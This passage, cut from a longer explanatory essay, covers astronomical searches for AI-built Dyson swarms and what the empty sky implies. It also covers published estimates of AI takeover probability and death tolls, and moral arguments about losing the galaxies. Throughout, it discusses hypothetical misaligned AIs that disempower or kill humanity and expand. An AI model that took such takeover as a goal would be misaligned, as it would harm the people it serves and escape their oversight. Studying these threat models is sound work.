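Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies and expected them to explain only a few candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy behind it, then applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them supplied the light at those wavelengths. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is an overestimate, since other steps in the search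 would have removed some of them, but it shows how a few false candidates could get through.

The search would also have missed a swarm that blocked all of its star's light, because the search started from stars that telescopes can see in visible light. An AI that wanted all of a star's energy would build such a swarm.

### Heat from whole galaxies

An AI that spread through a galaxy would dim the galaxy's visible light and brighten its infrared light. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for this in about 100,000 WISE sources. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) argues that a civilisation that can enclose one star should soon be able to enclose a galaxy's stars, so if spacefaring life is common, many galaxies should glow with its heat. The survey found no obvious case. Because dusty galaxies also glow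 in infrared, it could rule out only civilisations that used more than roughly 50% to 80% of their galaxy's starlight.

A radio test can help show whether a galaxy's infrared light comes from dust or machinery. Star-forming galaxies emit infrared and radio waves in a fairly fixed proportion, whereas waste heat from machinery would add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) applied the test to the survey's galaxies and concluded that galaxy-wide civilisations are either very rare or nonexistent.

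Two surveys from 2026 look for much smaller amounts of heat. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, studied 19,617 galaxies and concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into room-temperature heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on the heat and could never identify a real case, because it counts all of a galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat. It also discards galaxies whose colours suggest intense star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy full of swarms would have the same colours. Huang and colleagues had tried including those galaxies, and their limits barely changed.

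Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy separately, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms of known size to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could detect swarms that took only 4% to 5% of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies showed any sign of a swarm. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms that take a quarter of their starlight.

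In the largest search, which Curtis and colleagues describe, Brian Lacki checked about three million galaxies in 2016, some more than 2 billion light years away. He looked for galaxies so completely enclosed by swarms that they gave off only a faint glow, slightly warmer than empty space. He found none, but his search would have missed galaxies with warmer or less complete swarms.

These results are good evidence against civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop there, but weaker evidence against the intergalactic expansion in the argument. An expanding AI would take whole neighbourhoods of galaxies, so 19,617 galaxies close to one another are not 19,617 separate tests. We would also have little warning. The typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is about 270 million light years away. If an AI set out from there at 80% of light speed, its probes would reach us only about 68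 million years after the first light from its expansion, and we could see it coming only during that interval.

### Four readings of the silence

Perhaps almost no other civilisation has got as far as ours. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, treat the rate at which civilisations like ours appear as uncertain by more than 100 powers of ten. Given that uncertainty, an empty sky should not be very surprising. On this reading, the resources in step 1 are all still unclaimed, and the empty sky is no evidence about steps 4 and 5, because there have been no other superintelligences whose appetite or power we could have observed.

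Or expanders exist but are too far away to see yet. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues call them "grabby aliens". Nobody can evolve in a region that expanders have already filled, so every young civilisation finds itself in empty space, however common expanders are elsewhere. This weakens the inference from the fact that none has arrived here. Speed explains why none is visible. In Olson and Ord's model, if *N* is the average number of expanders whose light could have reached us by now, and *v* is their speed as a fraction of light speed, then

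- *N* × *v*³ of them would already be here, and
- *N* × (1 − *v*³) would be visible but still on their way.

At half of light speed, seven-eighths would be visible. At 99%, only 3% would be.

Olson and Ord combine this model with the Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed rule that you should favour theories on which more observers are in your situation. Slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise, so the rule weights each expansion speed *v* by 1/*v*³. Someone who began with even odds between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed would end up 99.9% sure of the lower one. But slow expanders would be easy to see, so a search that finds none makes the higher speed more likely again. By their formula, the probability of the lower speed falls to 88% if the search would have detected one expander in ten, to 63% if it would have detected half, and to the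 original 50% if it would have detected them all. Olson and Ord do not say what share today's data would have detected.

If grabby aliens exist, then somewhere a civilisation or its AI has already wanted galaxies and taken them, which supports steps 4 and 5. But the region available in step 1 is smaller, because rivals will claim part of it, and much smaller still if the top travel speed is low.

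A third possibility is that machines spread without using much energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines 10-kilogram probes that carry archives, genetic material and tools, travel at 1% of light speed and build a few copies of themselves on arrival. Launching one would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in less than half a day. The probes could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years. Ivliev thinks almost any civilisation able to build these probes would want them as a backup, and would have good reasons to keep the backup small and discreet.

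He also argues that even discreet probes should have left traces in the solar system, and concludes that civilisations able to build them probably never arose within reach of us. Few people have looked for such traces. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests searching the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which old nuclear reactors would have left behind.

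If advanced machines do expand quietly, step 4 is doubtful, because an AI with a use for ever more energy would not leave nearly every star shining. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a more worrying possibility, that a civilisation might station "police probes" everywhere to keep rivals from taking over. Such probes could already be here, in which case most of the resources in step 1 would be unavailable to humanity. Step 5 would also fail, because the probes could stop an AI from Earth as easily as they could stop people.

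The last reading is that nobody expands at all. Step 1 fails for everything beyond the Sun if travel between stars is impossible, and step 4 fails if it is possible but no advanced mind wants to do it. Ivliev discusses a proposal of the second kind by Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in building an empire for prestige. This explanation requires every civilisation, and every faction within it, to make the same choice, because a single exception two billion years ago would have been enough to defeat it. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expansion unrelated to prestige, including escape from a dominant group, protection against disasters, and fear that someone else will take the galaxies first.

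### Why the silence does not favour safe AI

An empty sky is evidence about whether AIs usually serve their makers or replace them only if one of those outcomes makes an empty sky more likely, and neither clearly does. Either kind of AI would have reasons to expand, since it could use the energy, whether for its makers' descendants or for paperclips, and would want protection from rivals. From a distance, their swarms would give off the same heat.

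Even if friendly AIs were more restrained than indifferent ones, that would probably not explain why astronomers have seen none expanding. Suppose half of friendly AIs stayed at home, compared with one in ten indifferent ones. If there were 20 civilisations in range and every AI was friendly, the chance that all of them stayed at home would be about one in a million. It would be more reasonable to conclude that there were never 20 such civilisations.

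For the same reason, AI takeover is a poor explanation of the silence. Ivliev reports Michael Garrett's proposal that AI might destroy civilisations before they can settle other planets. That would explain the absence of the civilisations, but not of their AIs. Suppose each of the 2.6 million galaxies had produced one civilisation that lost control of a superintelligence more than two billion years ago. For even odds that no AI expanding at half the speed of light would have reached us, each AI could have only about a one in 3.7 million chance of being the kind that expands. The rest would have to destroy themselves along with their makers, or have goals that kept them at home, such as filling a single warehouse.

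Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that extinction of any kind could explain the silence only if every civilisation died out before launching its first probe. The gap between inventing dangerous technologies and launching probes could be as short as a few decades. Some species would also have spread across their own solar systems first, which would make them harder to wipe out.

Olson and Ord draw a gloomy conclusion for human survival. The Self-Indication Assumption lowers their estimate of *q*, the fraction of civilisations like ours that go on to expand, and they infer that every universal danger on the way is greater than it seemed. But *q* counts expansion, whoever carries it out. If an AI killed its makers and then took a million galaxies, a distant astronomer would count that as a success. Their result therefore raises the estimated risk from anything that prevents expansion altogether,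 such as a war that leaves no survivors and no working machines, but gives no such reason to fear an AI that expands. If AIs commonly killed their makers and then stayed at home, distant galaxies would be spared, but the makers would still die.

### What rivals would do to the stakes

In Olson and Ord's model, each civilisation's territory grows until it meets another's. If other civilisations will take some of the affectable universe whatever happens on Earth, humanity can lose only the rest.

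If the nearest rivals were 2 billion light years away in every direction and set out at the same time and speed as a civilisation from Earth, they would meet it halfway, leaving aside the expansion of space. Earth's share would have a radius of 1 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion, and contain about 4.5 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. The possible loss would be about 4,500 times smaller but still include at least 10^17 stars. If the rivals had a head start of 500 million years and travelled at close to light speed, Earth's share would fall to about 1.9 million galaxies.

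Rivals also increase the loss from delay. In the case with equal starts at close to light speed, each year of waiting moves the border half a light year closer to Earth and reduces Earth's share by about one part in 670 million, compared with one part in 5 billion without rivals. An indifferent AI that expected rivals would therefore have a stronger reason to hurry. One that cared slightly about people would lose about seven times as much by waiting a month for them as it would without rivals, though still only about one part in 8 billion of its total.

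If people died out and left no machines behind, alien civilisations could eventually settle many of the empty galaxies humanity might have used. An indifferent AI from Earth would reach those galaxies first and might well be able to keep the aliens out. If the aliens would have put the galaxies to good use, an AI takeover would therefore be a greater loss than an extinction that left them free.

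## Probability estimates by researchers and forecasters

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI takeover from growth models or the lack of visible alien civilisations, so any estimate relies on judgement. Published estimates range from less than one in 10,000 to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating the chances of different events.

### How many people a takeover would kill

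Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a one in four chance of ending in human extinction. He built that figure from several smaller guesses, the most important of which concern whether people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion.

He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He first put the chance that a small motive would fail at 20%, then lowered it to about 15% because the motive might turn out to be large. These estimates imply that people would survive the expansion in about 72% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.85). Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

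| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | Small |
| The struggle for power, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5% | 25% |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% |

The extinction figures add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

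0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The extinction figure depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly. A reader who replied to the notes could not put that chance higher than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, and changing nothing else, means people survive the expansion in only about 11% of takeovers. Doubling the chance that a small motive fails has a much weaker effect, lowering the survival rate from 72% to about 60%. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano could see someone putting the chance of slight concern as low as 50%, but not 10%.

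The expected number of deaths also depends on how violent the takeover is. In Greenblatt's estimate, roughly a third of the deaths come from the struggle for power. He doubts that an AI's slight concern for people would prevent many of these deaths, because killing people might help it win.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either almost everyone or relatively few people. He thinks people would fight back once their planet was becoming uninhabitable, and the AI would then either lose or wipe them out. He also expects armies, hospitals and power grids to hold deaths down until they failed, when deaths would soar. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

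Levin's main figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance of a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of it killing fewer than 1%. He adds that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure matches (29 + 4)/37, which assumes that half of people die in the 8% case and that the 63% includes no takeovers. If he calculated it this way, the 89% leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, including the comfortable disempowerment that Nesov forecasts.

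The two estimates are more similar in form than they seem. Greenblatt's 35% is an average over very different cases, not a prediction that a typical takeover would kill a third of humanity. Christiano guessed, in the same exchange with Soares, that a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions.

### How likely a takeover is

In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, which would lower the risk but leave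 it exceptionally high.

Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that the evidence Christiano cited included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

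According to Wells's subtitle, Christiano said that AI will probably kill most of us, but the words Wells quotes are weaker. Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely cause can still have a probability well below half.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is at the other extreme. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at less than 0.01%, beside a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". If that describes his reasoning, he rejects step 3 of the argument, that an AI's goals would give people no weight.

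*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the same figure for LeCun and lists Christiano at 46% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, so the people listed may be estimating the probability of different outcomes. The figures are second-hand, and LeCun's may not reflect his view after the past year's progress.

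### What AI researchers answered

The best-documented survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". The *FAQ* also mentions a larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but only 4% of the people they approached replied.

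Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions at random.

| Event | People who answered | Median probability | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

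Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median estimate doubled when the question specified loss of control, probably because a specific story is easier to imagine. Wording affected the answers about timing even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116.

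Answers also varied widely. For the question in the first row, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. On a separate question, 68% of all participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Another result is relevant to step 4, the claim that ever more resources serve an AI's goals. The survey listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median researcher rated only one, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not.

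Some critics think the survey exaggerates the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures would be too high.

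AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that participants who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of nonrespondents declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts it was that many. Even if a tenth did, and all of them would have answered zero, the share of researchers giving at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes would fall only from 58% to about 53%, assuming the other nonrespondents would have answered like the participants. Boycotts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

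### Forecasters and expert panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The sample of AI experts was small, so the uncertainty around their median runs from 0.5% to 10%.

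Discussion does not seem to have brought the concerned and sceptical camps into agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

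| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. A single overall figure would require a probability for each scenario. The 23% for rapid progress in the panel's first report was an estimate of the share of the panel that would later say the rapid scenario fitted best. The report seemed to present it as the probability of that scenario, and the institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

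In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points.

### Polls of people who already worry

Estimates are much higher among people who work on these risks. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The published results don't include a response rate. One critic on the forum objected that the organisers had selected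 guests partly for their outlook, so the survey mostly reflected views the group already held.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University, using a version of the question the researchers were asked. The attendees' median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

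### Who would hold the galaxies

These surveys either ask about deaths or combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. None asks what share of the reachable resources humanity would keep. Someone who expects AIs to take 4 billion galaxies but leave everyone a pleasant life around the Sun could therefore answer "almost certain" to one survey and "almost impossible" to another.

| Survey | What counts as the bad outcome | Whether comfortable survival on a tiny share would count |
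|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Probably, but not separately |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | No |
| Concerned and sceptical groups | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | No |
| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Depends on the respondent |

For the concerned and sceptical groups, a collapse meant a population below 1 million, or a world economy less than 1% of its present size, for at least a million years (Matthews, 2024). One respondent at the summit would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

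The forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) came closer to the subject, but participants debated whether to prioritize reducing "the chance of our extinction" or improving the futures in which "we survive". A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and settled the galaxies would count as survival. One participant put the chance of extinction in this sense at well under 1%, which is compatible with a high chance that AI kills everyone.

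Estimates of an AI takeover are the best available substitute for direct estimates of who gets the galaxies, since a takeover would leave humanity with effectively no power over them. Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover at 35%. Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover would end in extinction at 25%, a figure Shlegeris mostly accepts. Together, these imply about a 9% chance of a takeover with extinction and about a 26% chance of one that leaves survivors. Takeover estimates are still only a rough guide, because the AIs might never use the galaxies, or might care enough about people to give them a large share.

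### No record of accuracy

Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that turn out right or wrong. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction, because it can happen only once and no one would be left to score the forecasts. The best substitute is to check whether people who forecast near-term events well tend to agree about distant ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, that already had answers. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule predicting no change.

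Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. For one of them, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, they had given 2.3% and 8.6%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take more than a decade to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in less than three years.

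Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress may still be right about its dangers, but those who gave a low risk because they expected slow progress now have reason to raise their estimates. By the 2026 panel's figures, the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Knowing more about the arguments might also change some people's estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. These experts may therefore underestimate the danger. Alternatively, people who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading about them, in which case those who know the arguments best would be more worried even if the arguments were weak.

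## Moral arguments about the size of the loss

People who agree that AIs would take the galaxies could still disagree about how bad that would be. Step 7 of the argument is that humanity would otherwise have used those resources for something better. The loss is astronomical only if a huge future is worth far more than a small one. To consider that condition on its own, we can suppose for now that the AI would make nothing of value itself.

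### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain 10^13 stars. The supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation could reach, but aliens are less likely to have already settled a smaller region.

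He assumed that a civilisation could use each star to power a computer doing 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The number of simulated people alive at once would then be

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. This figure matters only if simulated people have experiences that count as much as anyone else's. Bostrom therefore made a second estimate for people with ordinary bodies. With 10 billion around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and delay would lose more than 10^13 lives a second, over a thousand times the Earth's present population.

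These numbers look like a reason to hurry, but an example shows why Bostrom still put safety first. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of ever settling the galaxies, which would then be usable for a billion years. Waiting 10 million years gives up 1% of that time. If the wait raises the chance of success to 51%, the expected value, as a share of the maximum, changes from

0.50 × 1 = 0.500 to 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.505.

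Waiting is slightly better, even though an enormous number of lives are lost. The example makes waiting look worse than it is, since galaxies last for many billions of years. By Ord's figures, a 10-million-year delay would put only about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

The conclusion depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. If value shrank by 1% for each year of delay, the same gain in safety would justify waiting only about two years. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be very small. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.

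### People who never exist

On a "person-affecting" view, people have duties only to those who exist or will exist. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person alive, a loss he thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. On the same view, if AIs took the galaxies but left everyone comfortable, the loss might be close to nothing.

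He replied that people alive today might live long enough to use the galaxies themselves. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. Extra wealth does little for people who already have plenty, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

Losing the galaxies would matter to living people only if an individual could benefit from an enormous amount of material. An equal share of 20 billion galaxies would be about two and a half per person. Someone who already had a star might gain little from the rest of that share.

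Another reply is that living people care about what happens after they die. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by Bostrom, critics said that counting only people's own years of life leaves out their wish for humanity to continue. Another commenter doubted that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, but Bostrom pointed out that they spend far more on the present population. Concern for the future seems real but limited, and none of this evidence is about distant galaxies.

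Person-affecting views are not necessarily selfish, either. One of their defenders said in the same discussion that altruism does not obviously mean creating new happy people while existing people suffer.

### Whether value keeps rising with numbers

A universe with 10^38 happy people might not be much better than one with 10^28. For instance, variety could be part of what makes a future good, and new lives would increasingly resemble earlier ones.

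Suppose one galaxy full of people would achieve 99% of the greatest possible value. An AI that left humanity the Milky Way and took everything else would destroy only 1% of that value, whereas extinction would destroy all of it. Someone who holds this view should care much more about whether people survive with a reasonable share than about who gets the other galaxies, which is nearly the reverse of Soares's priorities.

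Bostrom answers that his conclusion requires only that some significant part of value keep growing with the number of lives. If each life beyond the first galaxy were worth a billionth of an ordinary life, 10^38 of them would still be worth 10^29 ordinary lives. To avoid his conclusion, a critic has to say that extra lives eventually add almost nothing. This view is coherent, but people in the second galaxy would value their lives as much as people in the first value theirs, so the critic needs to explain why lives in the second galaxy matter so much less.

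### Tiny chances of enormous value

Large numbers can also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a minute chance of a vast payoff outweighs any ordinary good. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discusses an example from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. It takes the future to hold 10^52 lives, gives that figure a 1% chance of being right, and considers reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is

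10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

(Bostrom gave the much smaller figure of 10^20, but his numbers multiply out to 10^30.)

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with one chance in 10^30 of securing 10^52 lives. The project would save 10^22 lives on average, so a donor who maximises expected value has to fund the project and let the million die. Tarsney does not think choosing the project would be irrational, but he doubts that rationality requires it.

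He proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. On its own, this rule settles very little. It doesn't rank saving a million people for certain against tossing a coin to save three million, because the first gives a better chance of saving at least a million and the second gives a better chance of saving three million.

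But a donor who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value it already contains. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one of them dominate. Suppose the uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and a long tail on each side. The coin toss dominates once the average distance from the middle is more than about 2 million lives, while the one-in-10^30 project dominates only once that distance reaches about 10^36 lives. A donor whose uncertainty lies between those figures has to accept the coin toss but may refuse the project.

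Under Tarsney's rule, a donor who is uncertain enough, such as one who thinks alien civilisations might contain 10^40 lives or none, would still have to fund the project. The rule therefore makes fanaticism harder to justify but does not rule it out.

Many estimates put the risk of an AI catastrophe at a few per cent or more, so humanity as a whole hardly needs to rely on such tiny chances. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Fanaticism is a more serious problem for an individual donor or researcher, whose effect on the outcome may be tiny.

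### Risk in later centuries

Bostrom's comparison treats danger as something humanity passes through once. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that people who survive this century will face new risks in the next. If the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, the number of further centuries humanity can expect to complete is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

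If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity's expected future is four more centuries. It is 99 centuries if the risk is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Thorstad applies these risks to three earlier estimates of how many people could ever live.

| Where people live | Lives per century | Future lives with no extinction risk | At 20% risk a century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
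| Earth, for a million years | 10^10 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Even the reduced figures are generous, because they assume that each region is full from the first century.

Continuing risk also makes safety work now less valuable. If a century of human life is worth *v*, reducing this century's risk by an amount *f* adds

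*f* × *v* / *r*

to the expected value of the future. At a risk of 20% a century, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a twentieth of one century. In Bostrom's calculation, one percentage point was worth 10 million years. The difference arises because his percentage point is a change in the chance of securing the entire future, which requires safety in every later century too. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below two in a million per century.

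In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should expect to gain from reducing the danger. The "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay extremely low, would avoid this conclusion, but Thorstad doubts it.

His critics reply that they don't need to be confident in it. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that the expected value stays enormous if there is even a modest chance that risk falls to almost nothing. The Milky Way estimate in the table assumes settlement for 10^11 centuries. If there were a 1% chance of surviving that long, the average would be at least a billion centuries, however short the future was in the other 99% of cases. This is a strong reply for anyone who accepts expected value, but most of that value comes from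 an unlikely outcome, so the argument is open to the charge of fanaticism.

*Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that only a minority of many separate settlements would have to survive for the future to be large. The survivors would also have to found new settlements faster than old ones failed. If a thousand settlements each had a 1% chance of failing per century and nobody replaced the losses, their number would shrink on average by 1% a century.

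Thorstad also argues that people might not fill the space available. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, considers several possible futures, including digital people, and estimates an average of about 10^30 lives. Digital minds could copy themselves, so low human birth rates would not limit their numbers. Thorstad accepts that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to filling the space.

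His models cover only extinction, but they also apply to the loss of the galaxies, because an AI can deprive humanity only of a future it would otherwise have had. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a century, humanity's chance of lasting as long as light takes to reach Andromeda is about one in 70 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch design weakens this point, since probes that had already left could carry on even if humanity died out. If humanity could launch them within two centuries, it would have a 64% chance of surviving that long even at a risk of 20% a century. The settlements the probes founded would still face their own risks.

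### Whether people alive now should want faster AI

In 2003 Bostrom had already noted that someone with a person-affecting view has a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much danger such a person should accept. About 170,000 people die every day. The average person has roughly 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

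(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This *x* is the chance of extinction, but an AI takeover might leave survivors. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. If the AI gave the survivors its medicine, life expectancy would still be 700 years. On this view, people alive today could benefit on balance even if a takeover were certain and humanity lost every galaxy.

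A choice between building superintelligence now and never building it leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best delay. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe today, *g* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* the present death rate, *n* the death rate afterwards, and *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future. The best delay is

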